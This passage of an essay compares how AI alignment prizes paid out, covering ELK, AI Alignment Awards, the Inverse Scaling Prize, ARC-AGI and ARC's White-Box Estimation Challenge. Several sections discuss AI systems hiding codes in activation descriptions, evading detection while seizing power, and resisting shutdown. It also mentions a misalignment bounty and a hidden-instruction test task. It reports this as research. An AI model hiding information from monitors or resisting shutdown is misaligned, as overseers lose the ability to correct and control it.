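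The prize's effect on careers is easy to overstate, because a contest on a hard alignment problem attracts people who are already interested in alignment, and the judges then pick the most capable of them. Some of the winners were clearly involved before the contest began. John Maxwell and Ramana Kumar, for instance, had both received retroactive prizes for earlier proposals. Measuring the effect would require knowing what similar people did without a prize, perhaps by following entrants who just missed the bar. ARC has published no such comparison.

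The tiers' effect on effort is also hard to isolate. ARC received 197 proposals in about six weeks, so the tiers did not put everyone off. But ARC offered only one set of payments, along with personal feedback, a detailed report to start from and the attention of an organisation that was hiring. Nobody knows how many people would have entered for a single $50,000 prize or for no money, or whether they would have worked harder. Comparing the number of entries with other contests would not settle this, because the problems and audiences differ too.

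In a footnote to *Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge* (2026), the Alignment Research Center (ARC) wrote that its previous prizes had "either been more pedagogical or less central to our agenda". ARC did not name the ELK contest, but it had called ELK central to alignment when it introduced the problem, so "pedagogical" is presumably the description that applies.

### The ideas since 2022

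Some entrants kept working on their proposals after ARC's results. In *elk sub note taking in internal rollouts*, one entrant tried to answer the dark-side-of-the-moon counterexample by having an AI write notes on the future state of the world at every step of a plan. The entrant invited readers to find new counterexamples, so the builder-breaker game continued for a while without prize money.

The most popular idea in the 2022 contest was to have a second AI guess the predictor's activations from the reporter's answers. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) uses a similar method. It trains two language models together, one to describe another model's activations in words and one to recover those activations from the description alone. Marks is the paper's last author, although Marks's winning entry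 in the contest was about a different idea.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues ran into something like the problem ARC had predicted. In early experiments, some descriptions turned into garbled text even as the reconstruction of the numbers improved. To prevent this, they first trained both models on ordinary written summaries and then penalised descriptions that drifted too far from normal language. They saw no hidden codes in their later runs, but thought enough further training would probably produce them.

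This paper's acknowledgements credit Kit Fraser-Taliente with inventing the method and mention a similar proposal that Fabien Roger and Ryan Greenblatt made independently in 2023. The acknowledgements do not mention the contest, and it would be wrong to call the paper a result of the prize. So many people reached the basic idea in 2022 that it is not surprising others reached it later.

The method does recover some knowledge that a model has but fails to report when asked directly. In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) asked a fairly small model, Qwen3-8B, to judge the age of a blog's author, the period of a book and the native language of an essay's writer, phrasing each question in 32 ways. For almost every phrasing, the model did better when it read descriptions of a few of its own activations than when it read the text.

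This is still some way from solving ELK. The researchers could check the descriptions because they knew the right answers, but the hard case in ELK is one that people can't check. The descriptions also contain false claims. Bazzani and Mossing found that longer training made some of their scores worse while reconstruction kept improving, perhaps because the details that best help to recover the numbers aren't always the ones an investigator needs. The 2022 entrants who rewarded usefulness to a second AI were relying on the same details serving both purposes.

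Ideas that won no prize could still turn up in later work. Several entrants suggested training a model to imitate increasingly careful evaluators and then extrapolating to an ideal one. ARC discussed this under "other proposals", apart from the prizes and mentions. It worried that the model would learn to behave well only for evaluators like those in its training, and might do anything when asked to imitate one that had never existed. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training*, the 2026 proposal to train a model under many levels of oversight, relies on a very similar extrapolation.

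### ELK at ARC in 2026

Soon after the contest, Mark Xu of ARC put the chance of a full worst-case solution to ELK at perhaps one in three. ARC then worked on the more general question of how to estimate something sensibly when a proof can't be found. One common method is to assume that two quantities are unrelated until there is a reason to think otherwise. ARC described making this method precise as central to its approach to ELK.

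*Mechanistic anomaly detection*, as the Alignment Research Center (ARC) calls it, was meant to explain why a model normally does well and then flag cases where it seems to do well for a different reason. In the vault, the camera normally shows a diamond because there is one, but after a successful hack something else produces the same picture. An ARC researcher writes in *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (2026) that nobody has managed to turn the idea into a well-defined mathematical conjecture, and that it is "mostly on the back burner".

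ARC now focuses on estimating how a neural network will behave by analysing its weights, the numbers that training adjusts, without running it on samples. A visitor describes this change of direction in *My Trip to the Alignment Research Center* (2025) and recalls having trouble seeing what experiments ELK would suggest. The scrambling argument from the contest is still relevant to this work. If a finished network's workings could be hidden, analysing its weights might reveal nothing, so ARC plans to watch structure form during training.

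In *Returning to ARC* (2026), Paul Christiano, who co-wrote the ELK report and has returned to lead ARC, gives the organization about a 10% chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before AI makes its researchers' work obsolete. In the discussion under that post, an ARC researcher explained how ARC's method might catch an AI trying to seize power. The AI's operators would estimate the chance that an investigation would find something horribly wrong, and that estimate should jump when the attempt began. The researcher conceded that this would fail if the AI acted so skilfully that even an investigation found nothing, which is essentially the case of the stolen diamond and the hacked camera.

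## How other alignment prizes paid when entries fell short

Other organisers also withheld their top prizes, as ARC did. AI Alignment Awards and the Inverse Scaling Prize, a 2022 contest for tasks on which larger language models do worse, each advertised $100,000 but paid their best entrants far less. Organisers who promised their prizes to the best entries, regardless of quality, paid in full.

### Prizes offered and prizes paid

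| Contest | Top prize offered | Largest prize paid | Entries | Awards | Total paid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Alignment Prize, 2017–2019 (four rounds) | At least $5,000 | $7,500 | About 99 | 17 prizes | $60,000 |
| ELK prize, 2022 | $50,000 | $20,000 | 197 | 32 prizes, 24 mentions | $274,000 |
| Inverse Scaling Prize, 2022 | $100,000 | $5,000 | Over 80 | 11 prizes | $55,000 |
| AI Alignment Awards, 2022–2023 | $100,000 | $16,000 | 118 | 7 prizes, 5 or 6 mentions | About $66,000 |
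| AI Worldviews Contest, 2023 | $50,000 | $50,000 | 135 | 6 prizes | $225,000 |
| ARC-AGI prize, 2025 | $700,000 | $50,000 | 15,154, plus 90 papers | 13 prizes, 8 mentions | $137,500 |
| ARC-AGI prize, 2026 | $700,000 | Probably $275,000 | 98,208, plus 708 papers | Score, paper and bonus prizes | Nearly $1 million |

Several totals are sums of the individual prizes. The entry counts are only roughly comparable, because a team in the ARC-AGI prize could submit many versions of one program, while an ELK entry was a written proposal. The table includes the ARC-AGI prize because a hidden test measures how well each program does, but the prize is not an alignment contest and has no connection with the Alignment Research Center.

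The largest payment was 40% of the top prize in the ELK contest, 16% in AI Alignment Awards and 5% in the Inverse Scaling Prize. These percentages depend on how ambitious the top prize was as well as how good the entries were, so they are a poor way to rank the contests by quality.

### Paying the best entries of each round

Zvi Mowshowitz and Vladimir Slepnev, who ran the AI Alignment Prize, promised $5,000 for its first round in late 2017. They received over 40 entries, more than they had hoped for, and raised the total to $15,000 for six winners. A funder who guarantees a small sum and adds to it later never has to explain an unpaid top prize, but a small guarantee does less to attract entrants.

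According to LessWrong's *2017-2019 AI Alignment Prize*, the four rounds received 40, 37, 12 and 10 entries. The same page gives a total of $50,000, but its figures for the rounds ($15,000, $15,000, $10,000 and $20,000) add up to $60,000. The organisers' announcements confirm the first, third and fourth figures, so the higher total is probably right.

The organisers gave six prizes for about 40 entries in the first round and four for ten entries in the last, and the payout per entry rose from about $375 to $2,000. Participation did not recover as the odds of winning improved, although nobody could know in advance how few rivals they would have.

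Mowshowitz and Slepnev (2018) suspected that the third round, at two and a half months, had been too short. They kept the fourth open for five and a half months, guaranteed at least $5,000 for first place, and said they would try to give feedback on early entries. They also limited each participant to one entry, but this does not explain the continued fall in participation, since the third round's figure of 12 already counted participants. They closed the contest after the fourth round because participation kept slowing and they did not think it worth continuing in the same form.

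Most winning entries contributed to long-running research. In the third round, Vanessa Kosoy won $7,500 for a research agenda that set out which problems to work on and why. Mowshowitz and Slepnev praised it for giving reasons concrete enough for others to disagree with.

Alexander Turner won $2,500 in the same round for two posts on preventing an AI system from causing harmful side effects, such as breaking a vase while crossing a room. The first proposed a whitelist of permitted changes. The second addressed a problem Turner called "clinginess", in which an AI that avoids all other changes might also try to stop people from making their own. In the fourth round Turner won $7,500 for a different approach, which penalises an AI for changing its ability to achieve other goals. The contest therefore paid for three stages of work on a problem that is still open, whereas a contest with a single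 deadline could have rewarded only one.

Abram Demski and Scott Garrabrant won the other first prize in the last round for a series of posts on how to reason about an agent that is part of the world it acts on. Mowshowitz and Slepnev also gave $2,500 each to Ryan Carey and Wei Dai (*Announcement*). One of Dai's two winning posts was a list of neglected problems, so the contest also paid for identifying problems.

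### What the AI Alignment Awards judges paid for

AI Alignment Awards ran one contest on the shutdown problem and another on *goal misgeneralisation*, where an AI system stays capable in a new situation but pursues the wrong goal. For example, a game-playing agent that always found a coin at the end of a level during training may run to the end even when the coin is somewhere else.

AI Alignment Awards had told entrants to expect most prizes to fall between $1,000 and $20,000, with more only for exceptional work. The seven prizes fell within that range, from $5,000 to $16,000, and totalled $61,000. The organisers also reported giving five honorable mentions of $1,000, but they listed six recipients, including one who asked to remain anonymous. The message they wrote for supporters to pass on mentioned only "up to $100,000" for anyone who could make progress, not the more realistic range.

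The organisers of the shutdown contest asked for partial progress. Entrants could define the problem more rigorously, strengthen an existing approach or identify a new difficulty. Anyone who proposed a solution also had to explain how it might fail. Entries were limited to about 500 words, but entrants could attach longer papers.

Thane Ruthenis won $11,000 for work on why a system might learn an "upstream correlate" of its intended goal. For example, natural selection favours passing on genes, but people care about their children directly. Ruthenis offered a mathematical framework for this and argued that what a system learns next depends on the values it already has. The prize was largely for understanding the problem. The judges published a comment on each winner, and one of them, John Wentworth, wrote that the proposal "isn't particularly promising, as the author recognizes", but that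 Ruthenis had an unusually strong grasp of the issue.

Wentworth also judged Paul de Font-Reaulx's entry, which won $5,000. De Font-Reaulx observed that people can predict each other's preferences because they know that people often want one thing for the sake of another, and proposed that an AI learn this structure. Wentworth called the main idea interesting and new to him, but found little technical development of it. Ruthenis won more than twice as much for a proposal with less promise. The judges did not explain the difference in their comments, and the two entries are so different that it is hard to say what a fair ratio would be.

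Maximilian Snyder's $11,000 entry is a good example of a useful failure because it proves an impossibility result. Snyder considered two reasonable-looking conditions on an AI system that might be shut down. First, if two actions make shutdown equally likely, the system should prefer the one with the better average outcome. Second, if one action has a better outcome than another both with and without shutdown, the system should prefer it. The second condition is meant to stop the system from giving up anything of value to change its chance of being shut down.

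Snyder showed that the two conditions can force a system to prefer things in a circle. The following made-up numbers have that effect.

| Action | Chance of shutdown | Value if shut down | Value if not shut down | Average value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 10 | 0 | 9 |
| B | 90% | 1 | 11 | 2 |
| C | 10% | 0 | 10 | 9 |
| D | 10% | 11 | 1 | 2 |

A and B make shutdown equally likely, so by the first condition the system prefers A to B, because A has the higher average. By the second condition it prefers B to C, because B is worth one point more whether or not shutdown happens. For the same two reasons, it prefers C to D and D to A. These preferences form a cycle, so whichever action it picks, there is another it would rather take.

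Any solution to the shutdown problem must therefore give up at least one of the conditions. Nate Soares, another judge, expected the result to be useful because readers can ask which condition a new proposal gives up and why. The entry was also one of the easiest to judge, because a mathematician can check the proof.

Elliott Thornley won the largest prize, $16,000, for two theorems and a partial solution. The theorems imply, roughly, that if an agent meets certain conditions, then the more useful it is, the more often it will try to either prevent or cause its own shutdown. Thornley went through those conditions looking for one that a designer could safely drop, and chose *completeness*. An agent's preferences are complete if, for any two options, it either prefers one or is exactly indifferent between them.

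The difference matters because a small advantage is enough to end exact indifference. Someone who is indifferent between two jobs will take whichever one adds a dollar to the salary, but someone who cannot rank them, perhaps because one is in medicine and the other in music, may still have no preference after the extra dollar. Thornley wanted an agent to have this second attitude towards earlier and later shutdown, so that a small advantage would not lead it to interfere. To train this attitude, a developer would put the agent in the same situation many times and reward it for choosing different shutdown times about equally often.

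Soares called the entry "a great start" but wanted a shorter version and a deeper look at what else might go wrong with such an agent. Thornley had also listed several weaknesses, including that the agent might lose these gaps in its preferences as it became more capable. In 2024, after the prize, Thornley and colleagues continued the work by training simple agents in small grid-like worlds, where each agent could press a button to delay its shutdown. The agents learned to collect coins effectively and to choose almost at random between a short and a long run. This is encouraging for the training method, but the agents were far too simple to resist being switched off in any meaningful sense.

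Ethan Perez, Sam Ringer, Kamilė Lukošiūtė and Karina Nguyen won $6,000 in the shutdown contest for using language models to write 154 sets of test questions about model behaviour. They found that larger models expressed a greater desire to pursue goals such as acquiring resources. Perez was an adviser to the contest, so the organisers split the money among the other three. The entry gave researchers a way to measure whether models say they would resist shutdown, though it did not propose a way to make an AI accept it.

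The two remaining winners received $6,000 each. Pedro Afonso Oitavén de Sousa outlined a way to break an AI system down into progressively simpler versions until one was small enough to check completely. A judge called the idea rough but potentially promising. Elliot Nelson proposed giving an AI a reason to accept shutdown by making it expect that people would correct its beliefs and then switch it back on. The proposal depends on reading the AI's hidden beliefs well enough to correct them, so a full version might first need a solution to something like ELK.

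### A written standard for each tier

The Inverse Scaling Prize had a much more precise payment rule because its organisers were looking for something measurable. Larger language models trained on more data usually do better at a task. The organisers wanted tasks that showed the opposite trend, called *inverse scaling*, which might reveal harmful behaviour that would get worse as models grew.

The Inverse Scaling Prize offered one grand prize of $100,000, up to five second prizes of $20,000 and up to ten third prizes of $5,000. Its rubric had six criteria: the strength of the inverse scaling trend, how many kinds of model showed it, the importance of the task, its novelty, how well the examples covered the task, and whether other people could reproduce the result. For each criterion, the rubric described an entry that would win nothing, an acceptable entry and a grand prize winner. On the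 range of models, an acceptable task had to show inverse scaling on some public and some private models, while a grand prize task had to show it on every model tested.

A third prize required an acceptable standard on all six criteria, and the grand prize required the highest standard on all six. A second prize required an acceptable standard on all six and the highest standard on "some", with no number specified. Awarding the second prize therefore still depended partly on judgement, as did assessing importance and novelty.

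Entrants could plot results for public models before submitting, so they had a good idea of whether they had found anything. To prevent them from choosing examples that happened to work only on those models, the organisers ran the tests again on private ones. The contest had two rounds. After the first, the organisers gave feedback and let winners try for a higher prize by improving their tasks. Two submitted improved versions, but both stayed at the third tier.

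The organisers awarded 11 third prizes in total, one more than the advertised maximum, and nothing higher. At $5,000 per prize, they paid out $55,000 of the $250,000 pool. They said they had not found the kind of robust problem with major long-term relevance that would have warranted the grand prize.

The announcement of the final results gives over 80 unique submissions, including 43 in the first round, while the later research paper gives 99. The most likely explanation is that the paper's count includes revised versions of earlier entries. Depending on the count, 11% to 14% of submissions won a prize.

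The winning tasks were simple. In one, a model had to write a quotation that began "Absence makes the heart grow" but ended with the word "heavy". Larger models were more likely to finish with "fonder", presumably because they had memorised the saying more thoroughly. Another task redefined π as 462 and asked for its first digit. Larger models were more likely to answer 3.

Even with a detailed rubric, the judges could miss a flaw. One winning task tested a basic form of logical deduction, and a reader pointed out that the correct answer seemed to be "yes" every time. A model that always answered "yes" would get full marks without doing any deduction, so a falling score might only mean that larger models answered "no" more often. The organisers later added a caveat about the task to their data. Another task tested whether a model would follow an instruction hidden in text it was supposed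 to copy with the first letter capitalised. A reader found that one large model copied the text correctly if the text began with a lower-case letter, as the earlier examples did.

### Trends that later models reversed

More seriously, many of the trends did not last. One was the trend on the winning task *hindsight neglect*, which asks whether a person was right to take a bet, given the odds. In the ten examples at the start of each question, every good bet happens to win and every bad bet happens to lose. One question then describes someone who accepts a 94% chance of losing $50 for a 6% chance of winning $5, and wins. The bet loses about $47 on average, so taking it was a mistake.

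The task was too hard for small models, which answered more or less at random and scored about 50%. Larger models scored below 50% because they followed a misleading pattern in the examples, that people who won had made the right decision. A still more capable model might also take the odds into account and answer the question as intended, in which case its score would rise again. The organisers recognised this possibility in several winning tasks, which contained a hard problem and an easier, misleading one.

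By the time the organizers announced the second-round winners, Jason Wei and colleagues at Google had tested larger models on the four first-round winning tasks and found that performance on two of them, including hindsight neglect, started to improve again. The final version of their study covered all 11 winning tasks, using models with up to 540 billion parameters and about five times as much training computation as those in the contest. Performance kept getting worse on only four tasks as models grew, while on six it fell at first and then rose. OpenAI reported in 2023 that GPT-4 answered every hindsight neglect question correctly.

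So the contest had paid for a number of findings that were true only of the models available in 2022. The rubric could hardly have prevented this, because no standard could cover models that did not exist yet. A third prize required the trend on only some of the models tested, and the grand prize required it on all of them. The organisers also asked entrants, optionally, whether the trend survived when a model received better examples or further training. Paying only for trends that survived would have excluded some of the less durable results, but probably also most of the entries.

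The reversed results were still somewhat useful, because Wei and colleagues needed the tasks to discover that performance can fall and then recover as models get larger. That is a reason not to predict a model's behaviour from a few smaller ones. But the organisers had hoped to find problems that grow more dangerous with scale, and a task that larger models solve is poor evidence of one. The low tier at least limited the cost, since the hindsight neglect entry received $5,000 rather than $100,000.

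Judges of conceptual work face the same risk but are less likely to discover it. Wei and colleagues could run the same questions on a larger model and show that a trend had reversed. But if an approach to the shutdown problem turns out to be a dead end, researchers may just stop writing about it.

### Ranked essays and examples of misbehaviour

Open Philanthropy, a large charitable funder, paid for both AI Alignment Awards and the Inverse Scaling Prize. It used a simpler rule for its own AI Worldviews Contest in 2023. The contest asked for essays that might change its views on when transformative AI would arrive and how likely it was to cause a catastrophe. Open Philanthropy offered six prizes, two each of $50,000, $37,500 and $25,000, and paid them all.

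The judges did not endorse every argument in the winning essays, and they liked some for arguing clearly for a conclusion they disagreed with. This suits a contest with ranked places, since judges only have to decide whether one essay is more useful than another, not whether either is correct. With 135 entries, the contest was only slightly larger than AI Alignment Awards, but it paid out more than three times as much. Open Philanthropy could not pay less if the entries were weak, but entrants could be sure that somebody would win $50,000.

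In 2025, Palisade Research, a nonprofit that studies dangerous capabilities and behaviour in AI systems, ran a misalignment bounty for clear, reproducible examples of AI agents pursuing unintended or unsafe goals. It gave awards to nine of 295 submissions, or about 3%, compared with about one in ten for AI Alignment Awards and more than one in four for the ELK contest. Palisade's lower rate does not necessarily mean that it had a higher standard, because reporting a strange thing an AI agent did takes less work than writing a research proposal. Requiring reproducibility also gave Palisade a practical way to reject entries, since its staff could recreate the situation and see whether the agent misbehaved again. They still had to decide whether the behaviour was misaligned or merely a mistake.

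### The ARC-AGI prize and its hidden test

The ARC-AGI prize is for programs that solve unfamiliar visual puzzles. Each puzzle has a few pairs of coloured grids, and the program has to work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. An answer counts only if every square is right. The organisers keep the final puzzles secret, so they can measure how far a program is from the goal without relying on human judgement.

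In 2025 ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the contest, offered a grand prize of $700,000 for a score of at least 85%, up from $600,000 the year before. Nobody won in either year, and the best score in 2025 was 24%. The foundation held the 2025 prize money over to 2026, as stated in its rules.

ARC Prize still paid for progress when no entry reached its bar. The five highest-scoring teams shared $50,000, regardless of the quality of their entries. The fourth- and fifth-place teams received $5,000 each, and ARC Prize lists their scores as only 6.7% and 6.5%.

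A separate $75,000 was for papers that explained an approach. Judges scored each paper from 0 to 5 on six criteria, including novelty, how well it explained why the method worked, and how much it raised the chance that anyone would reach 85%. The last criterion directly measures partial credit, though the score is still an opinion. Judges in an alignment contest would struggle to use a similar criterion because they have no equivalent of the 85% line.

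The foundation paid more for an idea than for the best result. Alexia Jolicoeur-Martineau won the $50,000 first prize for papers with a very small model that scored about 8%, while the team with the top score, 24%, won $25,000. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), the technical report on the contest, says the papers were so good that the organisers added five runners-up, who received $2,500 each, and eight honorable mentions. The foundation's rules let it issue more or fewer awards than planned, so it kept some discretion despite having an exact test.

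Two years without a grand prize winner did not obviously discourage entrants. The contest received 15,154 entries from 1,455 teams in 2025, which ARC Prize describes as nearly identical to 2024, and the number of papers rose from 47 to 90. Entries to the AI Alignment Prize fell by three-quarters over four rounds, even though it paid someone in every round. The two contests differ in too many ways to attribute these trends to their payment rules, but a contest can evidently sustain participation while its top prize goes unclaimed.

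In 2026 the foundation changed the rules and offered $2 million across three tracks. For the original type of puzzle, ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-2 Competition* lists $275,000 for the eight highest scores, $150,000 for reaching 85% and another $275,000 for the best written explanation of a solution. The foundation called this last award the "grand prize", which had previously meant the award for reaching 85%.

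Four teams then scored above 85% in the results of 4 December 2026, according to Faisal's *ARC Prize 2026* (2026). Yi-Chia Chen came first with 91.25%. Faisal reports that the four shared the $150,000 bonus, although the published rules had promised it to the first eligible solution. EconoTimes' *Chen’s ARC-AGI System Records 91.25% in Offline Puzzle Test* (2026) reports that Chen also won the grand prize, which would make $275,000 the largest single payment. Faisal puts Chen's total winnings at about $450,000.

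One competitor's account suggests why it made sense to pay for more than a single breakthrough. Frieder (2026), in *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents*, describes a system that scored 87.22% on the contest's public leaderboard. It used several AI agents to write and test programs for each puzzle, another to check their answers, and various techniques to fit a large model onto limited hardware. Frieder concludes that top performance came from many complementary choices rather than any one component.

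A second track in 2026 used a harder test, ARC-AGI-3, in which a program has to explore a game without being told the rules or the goal. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Competition* offered $700,000 for a perfect score. It also guaranteed $75,000 for the best final scores and another $75,000 in June and September for teams that had published their solutions by then. These mid-contest payments closely resemble Delaney's proposal, because rivals could study a winning method while they still had time to improve on it.

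ARC Prize also had a separate track for papers, the *Paper Prize*, which guaranteed $75,000 for the top three and set aside $375,000 to award, at the organisers' discretion, to papers that scored above 4.5 out of 5. Entrants submitted 708 papers, almost eight times as many as in 2025.

Nobody won the $700,000 prize for a perfect score on ARC-AGI-3, and the best team reached 72.56%. Faisal reports that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% on the test outside the contest, using software that let it carry its reasoning from one move to the next. Astra was ineligible because ARC Prize requires entrants to publish their code and run their programs without internet access. The foundation will offer the prize again at the next annual contest.

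## Score prizes and insight prizes side by side in a 2026 contest

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) also combined scores with judged awards in its own 2026 contest, the White-Box Estimation Challenge. Most of the money was for the programs with the best scores, and a smaller part was for the method that taught ARC the most. All entrants worked on the same problem and could try for both kinds of prize, so the contest gives some idea of what each rule encourages. But no group of entrants faced only one of the rules, so it was not an experiment.

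### Predicting a network's average output

ARC ran the contest with AIcrowd, a company that hosts machine-learning competitions. According to AIcrowd's *ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge*, an entrant writes a program that receives the weights of a small neural network and predicts the average output of each neuron in the last layer when the inputs are random. Each neuron adds up its weighted inputs and outputs the total, or zero if the total is negative. The weights are random too, so the network is untrained.

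One approach, sampling, is to run the network on many random inputs and average the results. A white-box method instead calculates the average from the weights. For a single neuron whose total follows a standard normal distribution, calculus gives an average output of 1/√(2π), or about 0.399. An average over 100 random runs is typically off by about 0.06. The calculation gets harder after the first layer, because the totals no longer follow a normal distribution exactly and small errors build up across layers.

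ARC wants white-box methods because sampling may never reveal a failure that is very rare or that a capable AI system hides during tests. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte, Winer and colleagues, 2026) had already described methods that beat sampling on wide networks without using any samples. Those methods break down as networks get deeper, so the organisers chose networks with 32 layers for phase 1, four times as many as in the warm-up round.

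### A score that registers small improvements

The grader multiplies a program's squared error by the share of the computing budget it used, and counts any share below 10% as 10%. Lower scores are better. If a program exceeds the budget on a network, the grader replaces its predictions for that network with zeros. The organisers measure error by comparing each prediction with an average over many runs. Computing that average took about 15,000 times as much computation as entrants could use in phase 1.

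Under this formula, entrants can't improve their score just by taking more samples. Doubling the number of samples roughly halves the squared error but doubles the computation, so the score stays about the same. One entrant tested a sampling program at two sizes, the larger using 3.7 times as much computation, and got scores of 2.74 × 10⁻⁷ and 2.75 × 10⁻⁷. To do better, an entrant needs a better method or a way to run the same method with less computation.

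A one-person team that ranked about tenth in phase 2, 504aldo, in *Everything we tried*, published the score of every version of its program. A few of them show how the score followed its progress:

| Version | Squared error (×10⁻⁸) | Share of budget counted | Score (×10⁻⁸) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC's example program | 393 | 10% | 39.3 |
| Tracks how lopsided the neurons' totals are | 4.46 | 49.9% | 2.22 |
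| Also estimates how heavy their tails are | 2.26 | 49.2% | 1.11 |
| Small refinements and much cheaper calculation | 2.13 | 25.3% | 0.54 |

Even a 2.5% improvement in the score was detectable. In the ELK contest, by contrast, ARC had to judge whether a revised proposal required a new counterexample, and a small improvement might not have counted.

The score measured partial progress continuously, but the organisers did not pay for it continuously. AIcrowd's *Phase 1 of the White-Box Estimation Challenge is LIVE* (2026) lists score prizes for only three places in each phase:

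| Prize | Phase 1 | Phase 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Best score | $25,000 | $50,000 |
| Second-best score | $10,000 | $20,000 |
| Third-best score | $5,000 | $10,000 |
| Best algorithmic contribution | $10,000 | $20,000 |
| Total | $50,000 | $100,000 |

In both phases, 80% of this money was for scores. 504aldo reduced the score of ARC's example program by a factor of more than 70 but placed tenth and would have received no score prize. AIcrowd also offered community awards, typically of $500 to $5,000, for help such as useful feedback.

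### How ARC judges a contribution

Under the Alignment Research Center's *Algorithmic contribution prize guidelines* (2026), ARC chooses the contribution prize winner at its discretion, looking for the method that most improves its understanding of the problem. It prefers "mechanistic" methods, roughly those that derive the answer from the network's structure rather than from test runs. It is less interested in methods that depend on heavy sampling, finely tuned constants or careful optimisation of the code.

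Entrants for this prize had to send a written explanation of one graded submission. The organisers allowed an extra week after each phase for writing and welcomed negative results. ARC encouraged entrants to use language models, but asked them to say where they had done so and to label unchecked explanations as guesswork. It warned that it might skip entries that made dubious claims without hedging.

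ARC planned to start with the write-ups of the highest-scoring submissions and award the insight prize where new mechanistic ideas had improved performance the most over known methods. This standard is more definite than "interesting in other ways", one of the conditions for an intermediate ELK prize, because an entrant can remove an idea from a program, run the program again and report how much worse it does. The judges still have to decide which ideas are new, and they may give little attention to a good idea in a program with a poor score.

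*Phase 1 Write-Ups, Team Puffi* describes the separate programs the team submitted for the two kinds of prize. The mechanistic program scored about 18 times worse than the sampling-based one, but on 32-layer networks its error was 77% lower than the comparable method in ARC's paper. The team said the mechanistic entry did "not do great" but that they had wanted to put some effort into a more mechanistic approach. If the contest had offered only score prizes, that work could not have won anything.

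The two rules also rewarded different kinds of improvement. During phase 2, 504aldo rearranged the same multiplications to use less compute, which cut its score by 31% but barely changed the predictions. This counts fully towards a score prize, but it is close to the kind of optimisation that ARC said it was less interested in.

A contribution prize takes much more work to judge than a score. *Phase 1 Report, Submission 327801* ran to 82 pages. In a reply, another participant said they had struggled to read public write-ups of 20 to 50 pages and suggested a ten-page limit. They thought a limit might also encourage people to write more of the text themselves, since they found language models' prose hard to follow.

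### Did score prizes reward silence?

After phase 1, jamesrahenry, a security engineer who had placed 133rd of 311 entrants, published *A technique census of Phase 1*, a survey of the public write-ups. One entrant with a public write-up had scanned 1,405 graded submissions and found 864 that scored better than the entrant's own, nearly all undocumented. jamesrahenry concluded that "score prizes reward silence, contribution prizes reward publishing", and warned that the published methods were a heavily selected sample.

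The 864 figure is weak evidence for this conclusion because it counts submissions, not people. A team could submit up to 50 times a day in phase 1, and each write-up for the contribution prize had to describe exactly one submission. A team that made 20 submissions and fully explained the last one would leave 19 undocumented. Entrants could also email their write-ups to the organisers, and at least one sent them a fuller account than the one on the forum, so a missing public write-up does not show that a team hid its method from ARC.

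The number of people who published is more useful. jamesrahenry, in *predicting a network without running*, reports that 20 participants, about 6% of entrants, had published their findings by 18 August, including quite a number of the top-ranked ones. A high rank evidently did not stop everyone from publishing. Many of those who didn't publish may have had nothing new to report or no time to write it up. Separating these explanations would require comparing publication rates at different ranks, ideally with those in a contest that had no score prizes.

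Timing matters too. jamesrahenry's first survey, on 13 August, covered the 53 topics then on the forum. *A Technique Census of Phase 1* (jamesrahenry, 2026) added 14 more that appeared over the next five days, as the deadline for write-ups approached. By then phase 1 was closed to submissions, so rivals could no longer use a published method to overtake its author, at least until phase 2.

Individual decisions during the contest are better evidence of an incentive to wait before publishing. jamesrahenry left a sampling method out of one write-up while the competition was running. 504aldo published everything midway through phase 2, explaining, "We are not going to catch the top of the board". An entrant with a realistic chance of winning $50,000 would have had more to lose by publishing then.

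Sharing code can help competitors overtake the person who shared it, as happened to 504aldo. A participant noticed 13 exact copies of 504aldo's program under other people's accounts. Judging by the leaderboard, other entrants also beat 504aldo's score by cutting the program's computation by 7% to 22% without losing accuracy. 504aldo had released the code for others to use and was delighted. Meanwhile, 504aldo could not work out how the leaders were getting their results, including Team Puffi, which had published two papers at the end of phase 1.

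Secrecy can also lead people to repeat work. In phase 1, two teams independently built the same set of 66,048 carefully spaced directions for sampling the network's inputs, and two more eventually built it too. Once some of the methods were public, another entrant combined this kind of sampling with a different team's technique for concentrating computation on the most uncertain neurons, and achieved the lowest raw error of any method published by then. Delaney's proposal to pay for partial results along the way relies on this kind of exchange, but the White-Box contest offered a contribution prize only at the end of each phase.

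According to AIcrowd's *Townhall Summary & Recording*, a prizewinner must release its code under an open-source licence or forfeit the prize to the next eligible team. This should give ARC and everyone else access to the winning programs, though too late for rivals in the same phase to build on them. A team that narrowly misses a prize does not have to release its code.

### Failed ideas with measurements

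One phase 1 entrant published a list of 69 rejected ideas, with the measurement that ruled out each one. Language models did almost all the research, and Claude wrote the part of the report describing the failures. According to the report, such records are scarce because people competing for rank have no reason to study methods they already know will lose. A list of failures like this is useful because a reader can rule out in minutes an idea that might otherwise take a week.

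One rejected method reduced the random error to about 56% of its usual level, but it also introduced a systematic error whose square was about 2,000 times larger than the reduction could offset. The entrant turned this comparison into a general rule for rejecting any method that adds more systematic error than its reduction in random error can offset. Other entrants could apply the rule to ideas that were not on the list.

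A documented dead end can also be wrong. The same report disclosed that three of its analysis programs calculated the systematic error incorrectly, so at least one idea failed a test it should have passed. jamesrahenry describes a similar problem in several write-ups, which reported that a standard correction for lopsided distributions made predictions worse. The cause was a wrong sign in the formula. With the right sign, the correction made the final calculation about ten times more accurate. A funder who pays for failures therefore has to check them about as carefully as successes, since a false failure may put people off a good idea.

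Some entrants ruled out whole families of methods. One ruled out 54 by giving programs the true value of a quantity they would otherwise have to estimate and measuring how much the score improved. If a program still loses with the true value, nobody can win just by estimating that quantity better. Even a perfect version of the standard approach, which tracks averages and correlations from layer to layer, would have come about fifth in phase 1.

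Another entrant proved that, for an idealised network, no fixed set of up to 66,048 sampling directions could do more than 0.023% better than the set several teams were already using. This meant there was little to gain from looking for a better set of that kind. The entrant finished the proof after submitting the program, so it could not have improved their score, and a contest that paid only for scores could not have rewarded it.

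### The wait for results

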